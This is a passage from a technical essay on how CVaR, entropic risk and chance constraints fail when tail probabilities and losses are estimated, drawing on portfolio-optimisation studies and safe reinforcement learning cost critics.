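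Under a ceiling on CVaR, larger losses never stop counting, since a larger loss always raises CVaR if its probability stays the same. Limiting average losses can remove the perverse effect that Basak and Shapiro found. They replaced the VaR limit with a limit on the expected shortfall below the chosen level of wealth, valued at market prices, which is similar to CVaR but not the same measure. Under this shortfall limit, the investor loses less in the worst outcomes than an investor with no limit. In many of their cases, losses were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the shortfall limit, though the two were nearly equal for the more risk-averse investors with short horizons.

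A CVaR ceiling is still a limit on an estimate, so the search keeps favouring policies whose CVaR is underestimated. The ceiling also doesn't restrain the trader in Armstrong and Brigo's model, who can make the disaster rarer as it gets larger. Armstrong and Brigo show that a limit on expected utility can restrain the trader in reasonable markets if the risk manager's utility function is concave, and so penalises large losses more than proportionally. But to enforce that limit, the risk manager needs a good estimate of how likely the largest losses are.

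## How CVaR and exponential utility fail on estimated tails

CVaR and entropic risk both account for the size of a loss, but an analyst has to estimate them from the few observations in the tail. With 1,000 observations, the usual estimate of CVaR at α = 0.01 is the average of the ten largest losses. With 50 observations, the worst 1% is half an observation, so the estimate is the largest loss on record.

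### Minimising an estimated CVaR

*Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn, 2009; later version published as *Conditional value‐at‐risk in portfolio optimization*, 2011) simulates an investor who minimises such an estimate. The investor can buy or short five assets, whose average returns and correlations match those of five American stock indices. In the first of three markets, returns are normally distributed. In the other two, a shock hits all five assets in about 5% of months. The size of the shock follows an exponential distribution in one market and a power law in the other.

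Lim and colleagues generated 50 histories of each market, each 50 months long. For each history, the investor chose the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR among those with an expected return of at least 40 basis points (0.4%) a month. The investor knew the true expected returns, so the errors came only from estimating risk. The table compares the estimated CVaR, called the perceived CVaR, with the portfolio's true CVaR in the simulated market. The last column shows the true CVaR for an investor who minimised variance instead. All figures are in basis points a month and give the range over the 50 histories.

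| Market | Perceived CVaR | True CVaR | True CVaR when minimising variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 171–588 | 621–942 | 613–691 |
| Exponential shocks | 1,053–4,957 | 2,736–10,610 | 2,721–2,992 |
| Power-law shocks | 469–916 | 1,123–1,778 | 1,110–1,242 |

(The text of the 2009 paper quotes the exponential figures for a different problem, which has no target return, but its table of results gives them for this one.)

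In the normal and power-law markets, even the highest perceived CVaR was below the lowest true CVaR. In the exponential market, the worst portfolio had a true CVaR of 10,610 basis points, a monthly loss of 106% of the money invested. The investor could have kept the true CVaR below 3,000 basis points in every history by minimising variance, which uses all 50 observations, instead of CVaR.

More data helped, but slowly. With 400 months of data, or 33 years, the true CVaR in the exponential market still ranged from 2,728 to 3,388. Minimising CVaR did sometimes work better than minimising variance. When the investor had no target return and 200 months of data from the power-law market, minimising CVaR gave a true CVaR of 1,007 to 1,403, while minimising variance gave 974 to 1,764.

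Lim and colleagues conclude that heavier tails make the problem worse. Both markets with shocks have larger errors than the normal market, but the largest errors are in the exponential market, whose tail is lighter than a power law. The two markets also differ in how well the investor can hedge the shocks. An exponential shock takes the same percentage from all five assets, so no mix of them can avoid it, and it alone contributes about 2,600 basis points to the CVaR of an ordinary portfolio. A power-law shock affects some assets more than others, so the investor can partly hedge it. The very high values in the exponential market probably arise because the optimiser takes huge long and short positions that offset the largest shock on record but are dangerous in ordinary months.

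### How much of the error comes from optimising

To separate the effect of optimisation from ordinary estimation error, Lim and colleagues also drew random portfolios, without regard to their risk, and compared each one's estimated and true CVaR. The estimates for these portfolios were slightly too low on average, while those for optimised portfolios were generally much further below the true values. Lim and colleagues show this comparison only for the normal market, and they did not draw the random portfolios uniformly.

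Both gaps follow from the formula for CVaR, which is a minimum over a reserve a. If F(w, a) is the expression inside the minimum for a portfolio w, and F̂(w, a) is its sample average, then

E[min over w and a of F̂(w, a)] ≤ min over w and a of F(w, a) ≤ true CVaR of the chosen portfolio

The first inequality holds because the average of a minimum cannot exceed the minimum of the averages. For a portfolio picked at random, the estimate minimises only over a, so its bias is small. With normal returns, the largest of 50 losses averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean loss, while the true CVaR is 2.67 above it. The optimiser also minimises over w, which adds the optimiser's curse. On average, the perceived CVaR is therefore below the lowest true CVaR that any portfolio could achieve, and the chosen portfolio's true CVaR is above it.

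A second simulation indicates how large the error is with more data. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (El Karoui, Lim and Vahn, 2018) simulated ten stocks with normal returns and gave the investor 250 daily observations. At α = 0.05, the CVaR estimate depends on about 12 of them. Among portfolios with the same daily return of 0.1%, the true CVaR ranged from 1.3% to 4%.

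### A portfolio that seems to have no risk

The estimate can also fail completely. Suppose asset A returned 3% in one month and −1% in the next, while asset B returned 1% and −2%. An investor puts a share w of the money in A and 1 − w in B, where a negative share is a short position. The losses in the two months, in per cent, are

−1 − 2w and 2 − w

Both losses fall as w rises. At w = 1 the worst loss is 1%, at w = 2 it is zero, and at w = 12 the investor appears certain to gain at least 10%. There is no best portfolio, because a larger w always looks safer. If A had done better in one month and B in the other, one loss would rise with w while the other fell, and the larger of the two would have a minimum.

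Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, showed that this can happen with any coherent risk measure. A measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- a portfolio that never loses has a risk of zero or less;
- the risk of two portfolios together is at most the sum of their separate risks;
- doubling a portfolio doubles its risk;
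- adding a certain gain reduces the risk by that amount.

CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not, because it can violate the second condition. Suppose portfolio u beats portfolio v in every observed period. Buying u and shorting v, which costs nothing overall, would have made a profit in every period, so by the first and fourth conditions its estimated risk is some negative number −c. If w₀ is any portfolio, the second and third conditions imply

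estimated risk of w₀ + a(u − v) ≤ estimated risk of w₀ − ac

for every a > 0. As a grows, the right-hand side goes to minus infinity, so no portfolio can have the lowest estimated risk. (Their theorem allows ties in all periods but one. The proof needs a profit in every period, but exact ties practically never occur with continuous returns.)

For the worst-loss measure, which counts only the largest recorded loss, they also give the probability of this illusion. It assumes that returns follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal and some heavier-tailed distributions. With N assets and T ≥ N observations, a lowest-risk portfolio exists with probability

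p(N, T) = (1/2^(T−1)) × Σ C(T−1, k), summed from k = N−1 to T−1

where C(T−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T − 1. Equivalently, the illusion occurs with the same probability as getting at most N − 2 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With two assets and two months, this is one half, the chance that the asset that did better in the first month also did better in the second.

| Observations per asset | Chance of the illusion, 10 assets | Chance of the illusion, 100 assets |
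|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 32% | 44% |
| 3 | 1.2% | about 1 in 800 million |

With 10 assets and 20 observations, 32% of samples therefore contain a portfolio that appears to offer unlimited profit at no risk. The same figure applies to CVaR at α = 0.01, which equals the worst loss in a sample this small. For other coherent measures, 32% is a lower bound.

### The ratio of assets to observations

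As the table suggests, the change becomes more abrupt as the number of assets grows. Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard, in *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, used methods from statistical physics to calculate the ratio N/T at which it happens for large portfolios with normal returns. This critical ratio is almost exactly one half when α is 0.1 or less. A lowest-CVaR portfolio almost always exists below the critical ratio and almost never exists above it.

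Raising α to average over more of the losses does not help. It lowers the critical ratio slightly, to 0.4945 at α = 0.2, because the extra observations include ordinary periods with gains, which make it easier for a lucky portfolio to have a negative estimated CVaR.

Minimising estimated CVaR becomes dangerous well before N/T reaches the critical ratio. As N/T approaches that ratio, the optimal portfolio's estimated CVaR falls to zero while its true CVaR grows without limit, so the portfolio looks safest when the estimate is least reliable. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008), in *The instability of downside risk measures*, report that minimising variance produces a portfolio whose true standard deviation is about (1 − N/T)^(−1/2) times the lowest possible. With two observations per asset, that is 41% too much risk, whereas the error from minimising CVaR at the same ratio has no upper bound.

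In *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015) calculated how much data an investor would need to keep the error reasonably small. For any realistic number of assets, the investor would need far more data than they could hope to have, because a large institution may hold hundreds of assets and old returns become less relevant as companies and markets change. The calculations assume independent normal returns. Because the results were worse in simulations with heavy tails, Caccioli, Kondor and Papp expect the error in real markets to be at least as large as they calculated.

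An analyst could reduce the problem by fitting a normal distribution to the data instead of using the recorded losses directly. The estimated CVaR is then φσ − μ, where μ is the portfolio's average return, σ its standard deviation and φ = 2.67 for α = 0.01. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor show that this makes the illusion rarer but does not eliminate it. If some combination of long and short positions costs nothing and has an estimated average return above 2.67 times its estimated standard deviation, its estimated risk is negative, and the optimiser again increases the position without limit. With 10 assets and 20 observations of normal returns, this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples. VaR estimated this way has the same problem, with φ = 2.33. Fitting a normal distribution also introduces model error if the true tail is heavier than the normal distribution's.

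### Bans on short positions and penalties on large ones

The illusion requires unlimited short positions. If the investor cannot short any asset, every weight lies between 0 and 1 and a lowest-risk portfolio always exists. The same is true for an operator who divides work among several policies, because no policy can receive a negative share of the work.

Kondor and Varga-Haszonits argue that such restrictions "mask, rather than remove" the instability. If A beat B in every recorded month, an investor who cannot short B puts everything in A. In another sample, B might be ahead, and everything would go into B. They consider the masked instability worse in one respect, because an infinite position is an obvious warning, while a portfolio at the edge of its permitted range looks normal.

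*L_p Regularized Portfolio Optimization* (Caccioli, Kondor and colleagues, 2014) says that the ban eliminates the instability. The two papers are compatible if we distinguish the size of the positions from the choice of assets. A ban prevents the estimated risk from falling without limit, but the chosen weights can still change greatly from one sample to the next. *Optimizing Expected Shortfall under an ℓ1 constraint* (2021) finds that the ban has a useful bias, in that it tends to exclude the most volatile assets. The optimiser then chooses among fewer assets with the same data, so it can handle a larger N/T.

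A milder approach, regularisation, adds a penalty for large positions. Suppose each additional unit of a long-short position lowers the estimated risk by c, and the penalty for holding a units is ηa^p. The optimiser minimises

−ca + ηa^p

If p is greater than 1, the penalty eventually grows faster than the apparent benefit, so the position stays finite. With p = 2, for example, it is c/(2η). If p = 1, the position stays finite only if η is at least c, so it still grows without limit when the illusory benefit is large enough. If p is below 1, the position always grows without limit. Caccioli and colleagues prove the corresponding results for coherent measures in general, and show that an investor who allows for how large trades move market prices is in effect applying such a penalty.

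With p = 2, the investor still makes the bet, but a smaller one. Kondor (2014), in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, wanted banking regulators to require regularisation when they made expected shortfall their standard measure, because a false signal of riskless profit could lead many banks to take the same positions. He accepted that no penalty can replace human judgement.

El Karoui and colleagues penalise uncertain estimates instead of large positions, by excluding portfolios whose estimated mean or CVaR has a high sample variance. In simulations, the resulting portfolios were on average closer to the best achievable combinations of risk and return, and varied less. But the investor calculates that variance from the same returns as the estimates, so a portfolio whose rare large loss has not yet occurred can still pass both checks.

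### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted outcomes

CVaR has a second formula, known as its dual form, which shows how much error in the probabilities it can absorb. Let P be the analyst's model, and let Q be any other distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/α times its probability under P. Then

CVaR = max over Q of E_Q[L]

where E_Q[L] is the expected loss under Q. To see why, write q for the ratio of an outcome's probability under Q to its probability under P, so that q is at most 1/α. For any reserve a,

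E_Q[L] = a + E_P[q(L − a)] ≤ a + E_P[(L − a)+]/α

Taking the minimum over a shows that no permitted Q has an expected loss above the CVaR. The expected loss equals the CVaR under the Q formed by multiplying the outcomes' probabilities by 1/α, starting with the worst outcome, until the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier example, a catastrophe costs 100 and has a probability of 0.005. With α = 0.01, Q can raise this probability a hundredfold to 0.5, which gives the CVaR of 50. If the model never understates an outcome's probability by more than a factor of 100, the true distribution is one of the permitted Qs, so the true *expected* loss is at most the model's CVaR. The true CVaR can still be much higher. If the model gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.0001 and the true probability is 0.01, the model's CVaR and the true expected loss are both 1, but the true CVaR is 100.

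A strong search can produce errors larger than this margin. In the earlier example, where errors in log-probability are normal with σ = 1, the lowest of a thousand estimates is typically too low by a factor of 26, and the lowest of a million by a factor of 130. A margin of 100 covers the first error but not the second.

If the model gives the catastrophe a probability of zero, multiplying that probability by a hundred leaves it at zero. A risky portfolio can look riskless for the same reason. When an analyst uses recorded returns as the model, every Q is a reweighting of the recorded periods, so a position that made money in all of them makes money under every Q.

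### Exponential utility and the largest recorded loss

Entropic risk gives large losses exponentially more weight than small ones, so it might seem a safer choice. From n recorded losses L_1, …, L_n, the usual estimate is

(1/θ) log[(1/n) Σ exp(θL_i)]

The average inside the logarithm cannot exceed its largest term, exp(θL_max), and is at least that term divided by n. Therefore

L_max − (log n)/θ ≤ estimated entropic risk ≤ L_max

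Raising the risk aversion θ pushes the estimate towards the largest loss on record but never beyond it.

The true value can be infinite. If losses follow a power law with P(L > x) = x^(−a), then for every x ≥ 1

E[exp(θL)] ≥ exp(θx) × x^(−a)

The exponential grows faster than any power of x shrinks, so the right-hand side has no upper limit, however small θ is. The same is true for every loss with a power-law tail. Two policies with such losses both have infinite entropic risk, even if one is far more dangerous, so the true measure cannot rank them. Their estimated entropic risks are always finite and mostly reflect the largest loss that happens to be on record for each policy.

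An upper bound on losses makes the true entropic risk finite but does little to close the gap between it and the estimate. If a = 2, θ = 0.1 and the loss cannot exceed 10,000, the entropic risk is about 9,816, and doubling the bound roughly doubles it. The estimate cannot exceed the largest recorded loss, which has a median of only about 38 with 1,000 observations.

The estimate is also too low on average when losses are small and simple. In the example with p = 0.005, a loss of 100 and θ = 0.1, the true entropic risk is 47.1. If an operator runs the policy 100 times, there is a 61% chance that no catastrophe occurs and the estimate is 0. With exactly one catastrophe, the estimate is 54. The average estimate over all possible records is about 22. Sadana and colleagues prove in general that the average estimate is below the true value, because the logarithm is concave. They treat the optimizer's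 curse as an additional bias.

They illustrate the first bias with an insurer whose loss L follows a gamma distribution, which has a roughly exponential tail. The insurer's lowest acceptable premium equals the entropic risk of the loss, which is 2.4 for a risk-neutral insurer and about 3.27 for one with risk aversion θ = 2. In 10,000 simulations, the more risk-averse insurers substantially underestimated their premium even with 500 recorded losses. At θ = 2, the tail of exp(θL) roughly follows a power law with exponent 2.1, so its variance is barely finite and its sample average converges slowly.

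To correct this, they fit a distribution to the recorded losses, draw many samples of the same size from it, and measure how far the samples' estimates typically fall below the fitted distribution's entropic risk. They then add this shortfall to the original estimate. Resampling the recorded losses and fitting by maximum likelihood both left out too much of the tail, so they developed two ways of fitting the distribution that give more weight to extreme losses. Choosing insurance contracts with the corrected estimates reduced the insurer's risk on new data. But the method assumes that the probability of a loss above x falls faster than exp(−2θx), which excludes power laws, for which no finite correction could be right.

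Exponential utility also produces the illusion of riskless profit. If a long-short position gained at least g in every recorded period, holding a units of it lowers every recorded loss, and therefore the estimated entropic risk, by at least ag.

### Why exponential utility cannot protect against a zero

Entropic risk also has a dual form. If P is the model and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of another distribution Q from it, also called relative entropy, then

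entropic risk = max over Q of { E_Q[L] − KL(Q‖P)/θ }

To derive this, write ρ for the entropic risk and let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(θL − θρ). These probabilities add up to 1 by the definition of ρ. For any Q with a finite divergence, it follows that

E_Q[L] − KL(Q‖P)/θ = ρ − KL(Q‖Q*)/θ

Since a divergence is never negative, the left-hand side is at most ρ, and it equals ρ when Q is Q*.

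In the example, Q* raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.005 to about 0.991. The expected loss under Q* is 99.1, the penalty is 52.0, and the difference is the entropic risk of 47.1. Unlike CVaR, entropic risk sets no fixed limit on how much Q may multiply a probability. It subtracts a penalty for changing the probabilities, and a higher θ makes that penalty smaller for any given change.

Rearranging the dual form gives a guarantee for any true distribution Q:

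true expected loss ≤ model's entropic risk + KL(Q‖P)/θ

This guarantee is why people often call exponential utility robust to errors in the model, but it is useful only if the divergence is finite. If P gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound. The maximum in the dual form also excludes every Q that gives such an event positive probability, because the penalty on Q is infinite at any θ. Becoming more risk-averse therefore doesn't protect an operator against ice storms if its simulator leaves them out. The same problem arises if the operator uses the recorded losses as the model, because a continuous loss can always take a value that is not in the record. Robust methods that consider every distribution within a fixed divergence of the model also exclude these events if they measure the divergence in this direction.

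The analyst could avoid zeros by giving every conceivable loss a small positive probability, but the result may then depend on numbers that nobody can estimate. Suppose the only possible loss is 1,000 and θ is again 0.1. If its probability in the model is zero, the entropic risk is 0. If its probability is 10^−30, the entropic risk is about 309.

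## The same errors under a limit and under a risk-sensitive objective

Suppose a policy has probability p = 0.001 of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 100. The table shows how this policy fares under a chance constraint with ε = 0.0005, CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes, and entropic risk with θ = 0.1, first with correct estimates and then with three errors.

| Estimates used | Limit on p | CVaR | Entropic risk |
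|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | forbidden | 10 | 31.4 |
| p ten times too low | allowed | 1 | 11.6 |
| Loss half its true size | forbidden | 5 | 1.4 |
| Catastrophe missing from the model | allowed | 0 | 0 |

An error in p changes whether the limit allows the policy only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. The limit would still forbid the policy at an estimate of 0.0006, but would allow it at 0.0004, just as it would at zero. The error in the loss has no effect because the limit does not depend on severity.

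As long as p is below 1%, CVaR is the loss times p/0.01, so underestimating either the loss or p lowers it proportionally. Entropic risk is more sensitive here to errors in the loss than to errors in p. With correct estimates, the catastrophe contributes 0.001 × exp(10), or about 22, to the average inside the logarithm, and the harmless outcomes contribute about 1. While the catastrophe dominates, entropic risk is roughly L + (log p)/θ, and underestimating p tenfold lowers it by at most (log 10)/θ, or 23. Halving the loss cuts the catastrophe's contribution from 22 to 0.15. The harmless outcomes then dominate, and entropic risk falls to less than a twentieth of its correct value. In the last row, the policy appears perfectly safe under all three designs.

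Whether these errors change the policy that a risk-sensitive objective selects depends on the reward. Suppose the dangerous policy earns 8 more than a riskless one, and the operator subtracts the full risk measure from the reward. With correct estimates, both objectives select the riskless policy. The error in p makes the CVaR objective select the dangerous policy, because the extra reward of 8 exceeds the estimated CVaR of 1, but the entropic objective still selects the riskless one. The error in the loss makes both objectives select the dangerous policy, while the limit still forbids it. If the dangerous policy earned 15 more than the riskless one, the error in p would make the entropic objective select it too, and the CVaR objective would select it even with correct estimates.

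### Where the search looks for errors

Under a risk-sensitive objective, every fall in a policy's estimated risk improves its score, so a strong search favours underestimates at every level of risk. A limit does not distinguish among the policies that meet it. Suppose the 1,000 policies in the earlier example all have the same reward and a true p of 0.001, with normal log-probability errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A strong search under the risk-sensitive objective picks the policy with the lowest estimate, which is typically 26 times too low. If the operator only requires the estimate to be at most 0.002, about 760 policies pass, and one picked at random from these typically has an estimate 1.5 times too low.

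*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difference in solvers that enforce a limit through a Lagrange multiplier. When the multiplier is positive, the solver looks for policies with a low estimated cost, so the optimizer's curse applies. In the paper's modified objective, the cost term disappears once the estimated cost is far enough below the threshold, and the solver maximises reward alone.

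A slack limit therefore doesn't favour policies whose risk is underestimated. But maximising reward usually leads to a policy at the edge of the permitted set, where underestimates matter again. With a limit of 0.0005 in the example above, about 240 of the 1,000 policies pass although none should, and their true risk is typically 3.6 times the estimate.

A larger estimation error does not always make the choice more dangerous. In this example, the policy the operator chooses has a true p of 0.001 every time. When true risks differ, searching for low estimates also reduces the true risk somewhat, whereas searching for high reward among the policies that pass a limit tends to favour the most dangerous ones.

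### Errors in level and errors in ranking

Wu and colleagues point out that a badly wrong reward estimate can still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. A cost estimate, however, has to be right in absolute terms, because the solver compares it with a fixed threshold.

Policies A, B and C from earlier have rewards of 10, 12 and 30 and catastrophe probabilities of 0.005, 0.009 and 0.012. If every estimated probability is half the true value, C's estimate is 0.006, which is within the limit of 0.01, so an operator who maximises reward under that limit chooses C instead of B. The order of the policies by risk doesn't change, so an operator who simply minimised risk would still choose A.

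An objective that combines risk with reward is less secure against these errors. Subtracting a tenth of the CVaR from the reward gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 3. With the halved probabilities both score 7.5, and any larger common underestimate puts B ahead. For CVaR, multiplying all the probability estimates by the same factor has the same effect as multiplying the weight on risk by that factor. Entropic risk is much less sensitive to this kind of error, because a common factor shifts the entropic risk of every policy with a large loss by nearly the same amount. Halving the probabilities reduces the gap between the CVaRs of A and B from 40 to 20, but leaves the gap between their entropic risks at about 5.8.

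Now suppose the estimates of A and B are swapped and C is not available. Under the limit, both policies still pass and the operator correctly chooses B. Under the CVaR objective, A scores 1 and B scores 7, so the operator chooses B even though A is really better. An error in ranking can therefore lead to the wrong choice under an objective without affecting the choice under a limit.

### When a price is equivalent to a limit

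Every price on risk corresponds to some limit. Suppose policy x* maximises R(x) − λp(x), where R is reward, p is risk and λ is the price. For any other policy x,

R(x) ≤ R(x*) − λ(p(x*) − p(x))

If x is no riskier than x*, the right-hand side is at most R(x*). So x* is also the best policy under a limit set at its own risk, p(x*).

The converse holds if the best available reward is a concave function of the permitted risk, because setting λ to the function's slope at ε then leads to the same choice as the limit. Without concavity, there may be no such λ. Policy B, for example, is the best choice under a limit of 0.01, but it beats A only if λ is below 500 and beats C only if λ is above 6,000, so no λ selects it. An operator who may randomise between policies can restore concavity. Choosing C five times in seven and A otherwise gives an average probability of catastrophe of exactly 0.01 and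 raises the average reward from 12 to 24.3.

At the multiplier that supports this mixture, about 2,857, A and C have the same score, so any underestimate of C's risk gives C the highest score. The multiplier can be just as unstable. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that for a fixed policy with expected cost c and threshold d, the solver chooses the multiplier λ to minimise λ(d − c). This expression is linear in λ, so the best multiplier is zero if c is below d and the highest permitted value if c is above d. The multiplier jumps between these extremes even when the cost estimates are exact. If they are inexact, a small error near the threshold can move it to the wrong extreme, although most solvers adjust it gradually, so this takes time.

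### A price under wrong estimates

A limit on estimated risk and a penalty on it that lead to the same choice when the estimates are correct may lead to different choices when they are wrong. In the earlier example, where the highest available reward at true risk p is 1,000√p, a limit of 0.01 was equivalent to a penalty of 5,000 per unit of risk. When every estimate is halved, the true risk under the limit rises to 0.02. An operator who uses the penalty instead maximises 1,000√p − 2,500p and takes a true risk of 0.04.

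The same error can also raise the true risk more under a limit than under a fixed penalty per unit of estimated risk. If the highest available reward is 1,000 − 1/p, the error again doubles the true risk under the limit, but raises it only to about 0.014 under the penalty. An operator facing the penalty takes more risk until the extra reward per unit of estimated risk falls to the penalty rate. When the extra reward falls quickly, underestimating risk leads the operator to take only a little more of it.

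A fixed penalty weight on CVaR is most dangerous when reward can grow without bound. If the catastrophe is a loss of 100, its CVaR can never exceed 100, so a weight of one tenth subtracts at most 10. A policy that makes the catastrophe certain will still be chosen over a riskless one if it earns over 10 more. The danger is greater when the operator can scale up the whole activity. Suppose each unit earns 1 and has a true CVaR of 12, which the operator estimates at 9. At the true CVaR, each unit scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the best choice is to do nothing. At the estimated CVaR, each unit scores 0.1, so the total score rises with every unit added and the objective sets no limit on size. With the same estimate, a ceiling of 120 on CVaR would allow 13.3 units instead of 10. The true CVaR would then be 160, which is a third above the ceiling but finite.

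Experiments confirm that the right penalty multiplier depends on the problem and on how the operator records losses. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers lowered the recorded penalty for unsafe states and then needed a larger multiplier to get similar results. In the table above, doubling the multiplier would correct the CVaR penalty for the halved loss, but the entropic penalty would need a multiplier about 23 times as large.

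In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), capping the penalty multiplier at 2 left the average cost at more than 8 times the threshold in a simulated driving task and more than 13 times in a drone task. A cap of 5 brought the drone's cost well within the threshold, but in tasks where costs were already low, large caps sometimes reduced reward. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest tested multiplier that preserved at least three quarters of the unpenalised reward ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments. A multiplier tuned in one of these environments could therefore be far too low or too high in another.

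### Small errors at the edge of a limit

Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, ask how much the actual risk of an optimised position can exceed its perceived risk if the model is slightly wrong. They compare minimising VaR with minimising CVaR. In one problem, losses must lie between zero and a fixed maximum, and the investor must raise a given amount of money. The position with the lowest VaR loses the maximum with exactly the probability that VaR ignores.

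Suppose this position loses 100 with probability 1% and 2 otherwise. Its VaR at the 1% level is 2 and its CVaR is 100. If the true probability of the large loss is 1.01%, the VaR rises to 100 while the CVaR stays at 100. Embrechts and colleagues prove that minimising VaR is not robust in any of the three problems they study, and that minimising CVaR is robust in two of them under fairly mild conditions. In the third, a complete market without bounds on the position, minimising CVaR is robust only when the best choice is a perfect hedge. If protection against some outcomes is too expensive relative to their probability, that problem has no solution.

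The CVaR result also requires a restriction on how wrong the model's tail can be. A model that leaves out a one in a billion chance of losing a trillion is almost exactly right about probabilities. At the 1% level, including that chance adds nothing to VaR but adds 100,000 to CVaR. Embrechts and colleagues accept that minimising CVaR may be as problematic as minimising VaR when losses could have an infinite mean. They also note that an earlier comparison, which applied both measures to the same fixed position, favoured VaR. Their result differs because the investor chooses a different position under each measure.

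### What a CVaR ceiling costs as the limit gets stricter

An operator who wants a safety margin can replace the limit on probability with a ceiling on CVaR, which is stricter. Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart (2024), in *Optimization Under Rare Events*, calculated how much profit this loses as ε goes to zero, assuming that the true distribution is known and that profit and losses are both linear in the decision. The ratio of profit under the CVaR ceiling to profit under the probability limit approaches 1 with light tails, and 1 − 1/a with power-law tails of exponent a > 1.

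The earlier example, in which an agent with exposure x to a power-law shock Z suffers a catastrophe if xZ exceeds 1, shows why. The limit on probability allows x = ε^(1/a). Under a power law, losses beyond the VaR average a/(a − 1) times the VaR, however extreme the VaR is. The CVaR ceiling therefore allows only (1 − 1/a) times as much exposure, which is half as much for a = 2 and two thirds for a = 3. If Z is exponential instead, losses beyond the VaR exceed it by a fixed average amount, so the ratio of the two allowed exposures approaches 1 as the VaR grows, but slowly. The CVaR ceiling then allows 18% less exposure than the probability limit at ε = 0.01, 10% less at 10^−4 and still 7% less at 10^−6.

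Two other papers support this pattern. *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities and Buffer Probabilities* (Budhiraja, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that, for averages of many independent variables, a probability and its CVaR-type counterpart shrink at the same exponential rate under suitable conditions. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) extended the comparison to problems where a stricter limit requires more resources, such as power network capacity. In its transport example, the CVaR solution used about 1.12 times the necessary resources with light-tailed demand and 1.93 times with heavy-tailed demand.

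The sacrifice gives some protection against errors in the estimates. In the exposure example, the CVaR ceiling lowers the true probability to ε/2.7 if the tail is exponential, ε/3.4 if a = 3 and ε/4 if a = 2. This margin doesn't grow as ε shrinks, even though a wrong tail does more damage. At ε = 10^−6, estimating a as 3 instead of 2 led to 100 times the permitted risk under the limit on probability. A CVaR ceiling calculated from the same wrong tail still allows 44 times the permitted risk.

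Sampling error can also exceed this margin. When Deo and Murthy used 1,000 observations to limit the probability of failure to 0.001 in a transport problem, the true probability averaged about 0.032 with light tails and 0.006 with heavy tails. They also propose scaling the CVaR solution back until its probability of failure just reaches ε, which makes it nearly optimal as ε goes to zero. This scaling removes the margin and requires an accurate estimate of the probability.

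### Which design degrades less

An operator who can estimate probabilities but not damages has good reason to use a limit. If the estimated probabilities are likely to all be wrong by the same factor, entropic risk keeps the balance between reward and risk almost unchanged, as long as the estimated losses are large and accurate. For small errors around the permitted probability, CVaR is safer than VaR unless the tail is so heavy that the mean may be infinite. None of these designs protects against a catastrophe that the model omits.

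When each policy's estimate has its own error, whether a limit or a risk-sensitive objective works better depends on how quickly reward rises with risk. Suppose the true log-probabilities of catastrophe for 1,000 policies and the errors in their estimates are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The operator either limits estimated risk to the median policy's true risk or subtracts 1 from the reward for every tenfold rise in estimated risk, much as entropic risk does for large losses.

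If reward rises at all with true risk, the policy chosen under the limit typically has six times the permitted risk. Under the risk-sensitive objective, if reward rises by 0.5 for every tenfold rise in true risk, the chosen policy typically has about a quarter of the median risk. If reward rises by 2 for every tenfold rise, the chosen policy has about ten times the median risk, and correct estimates would have led to an even riskier one because the objective penalises risk too little.

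With a million policies, the limit typically leads to a policy with about 21 times the permitted risk. The risk-sensitive objective leads to a policy about nine times safer than the median when reward rises by 0.5, and about 31 times more dangerous when it rises by 2.

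## Learned cost estimates in reinforcement learning

The operator in the earlier examples had an estimate of every policy's risk before choosing one, but a reinforcement learning program considers too many policies to test each. Instead, it trains a cost critic, a function that predicts the total future cost of taking a given action in a given state, and uses the predictions to improve its policy. The critic learns partly from its own earlier predictions, so an underestimate in one state can spread to others.

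### How an underestimate spreads

Let Q(s, a) be the critic's prediction for action a in state s. Suppose the action costs c immediately and leads to state s′. When the program is trying to reduce cost, a common rule moves Q(s, a) towards

c + γ × min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where the discount factor γ gives later costs less weight. This rule is called the Bellman update. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, explain the effect of the minimum with an argument that goes back to Thrun and Schwartz in 1993. Even if the errors average zero, the lowest prediction tends to be below the lowest true cost, which is the optimizer's curse with actions in place of policies. The update then copies the underestimate into the prediction for s, which in turn becomes a target for earlier states.

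Suppose a delivery robot has ten steps left. At each step it chooses among three actions that all cost 3 and lead to the same next state. Without discounting, every route costs 30, which exceeds the limit of 25. The critic's prediction for each action has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. At the last step, the lowest of the three predictions averages 2.15, which is 0.85 too low. One step earlier, the target already includes this error, and taking the lowest of three new predictions adds another 0.85 to it. Over ten steps the error grows to about 8.5, so the critic predicts a cost of 21.5 on average. The prediction falls below the limit about 93% of the time, compared with about 6% if the robot had fixed its route before seeing any predictions.

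With ten actions at each step, the average prediction would be 14.6, less than half the true cost. In a task with no fixed end, discounting keeps the shortfall finite, but with three actions and γ = 0.99 it could reach 85. The shortfall is smaller if one action has a clearly lower cost than the others or if the predictions share errors.

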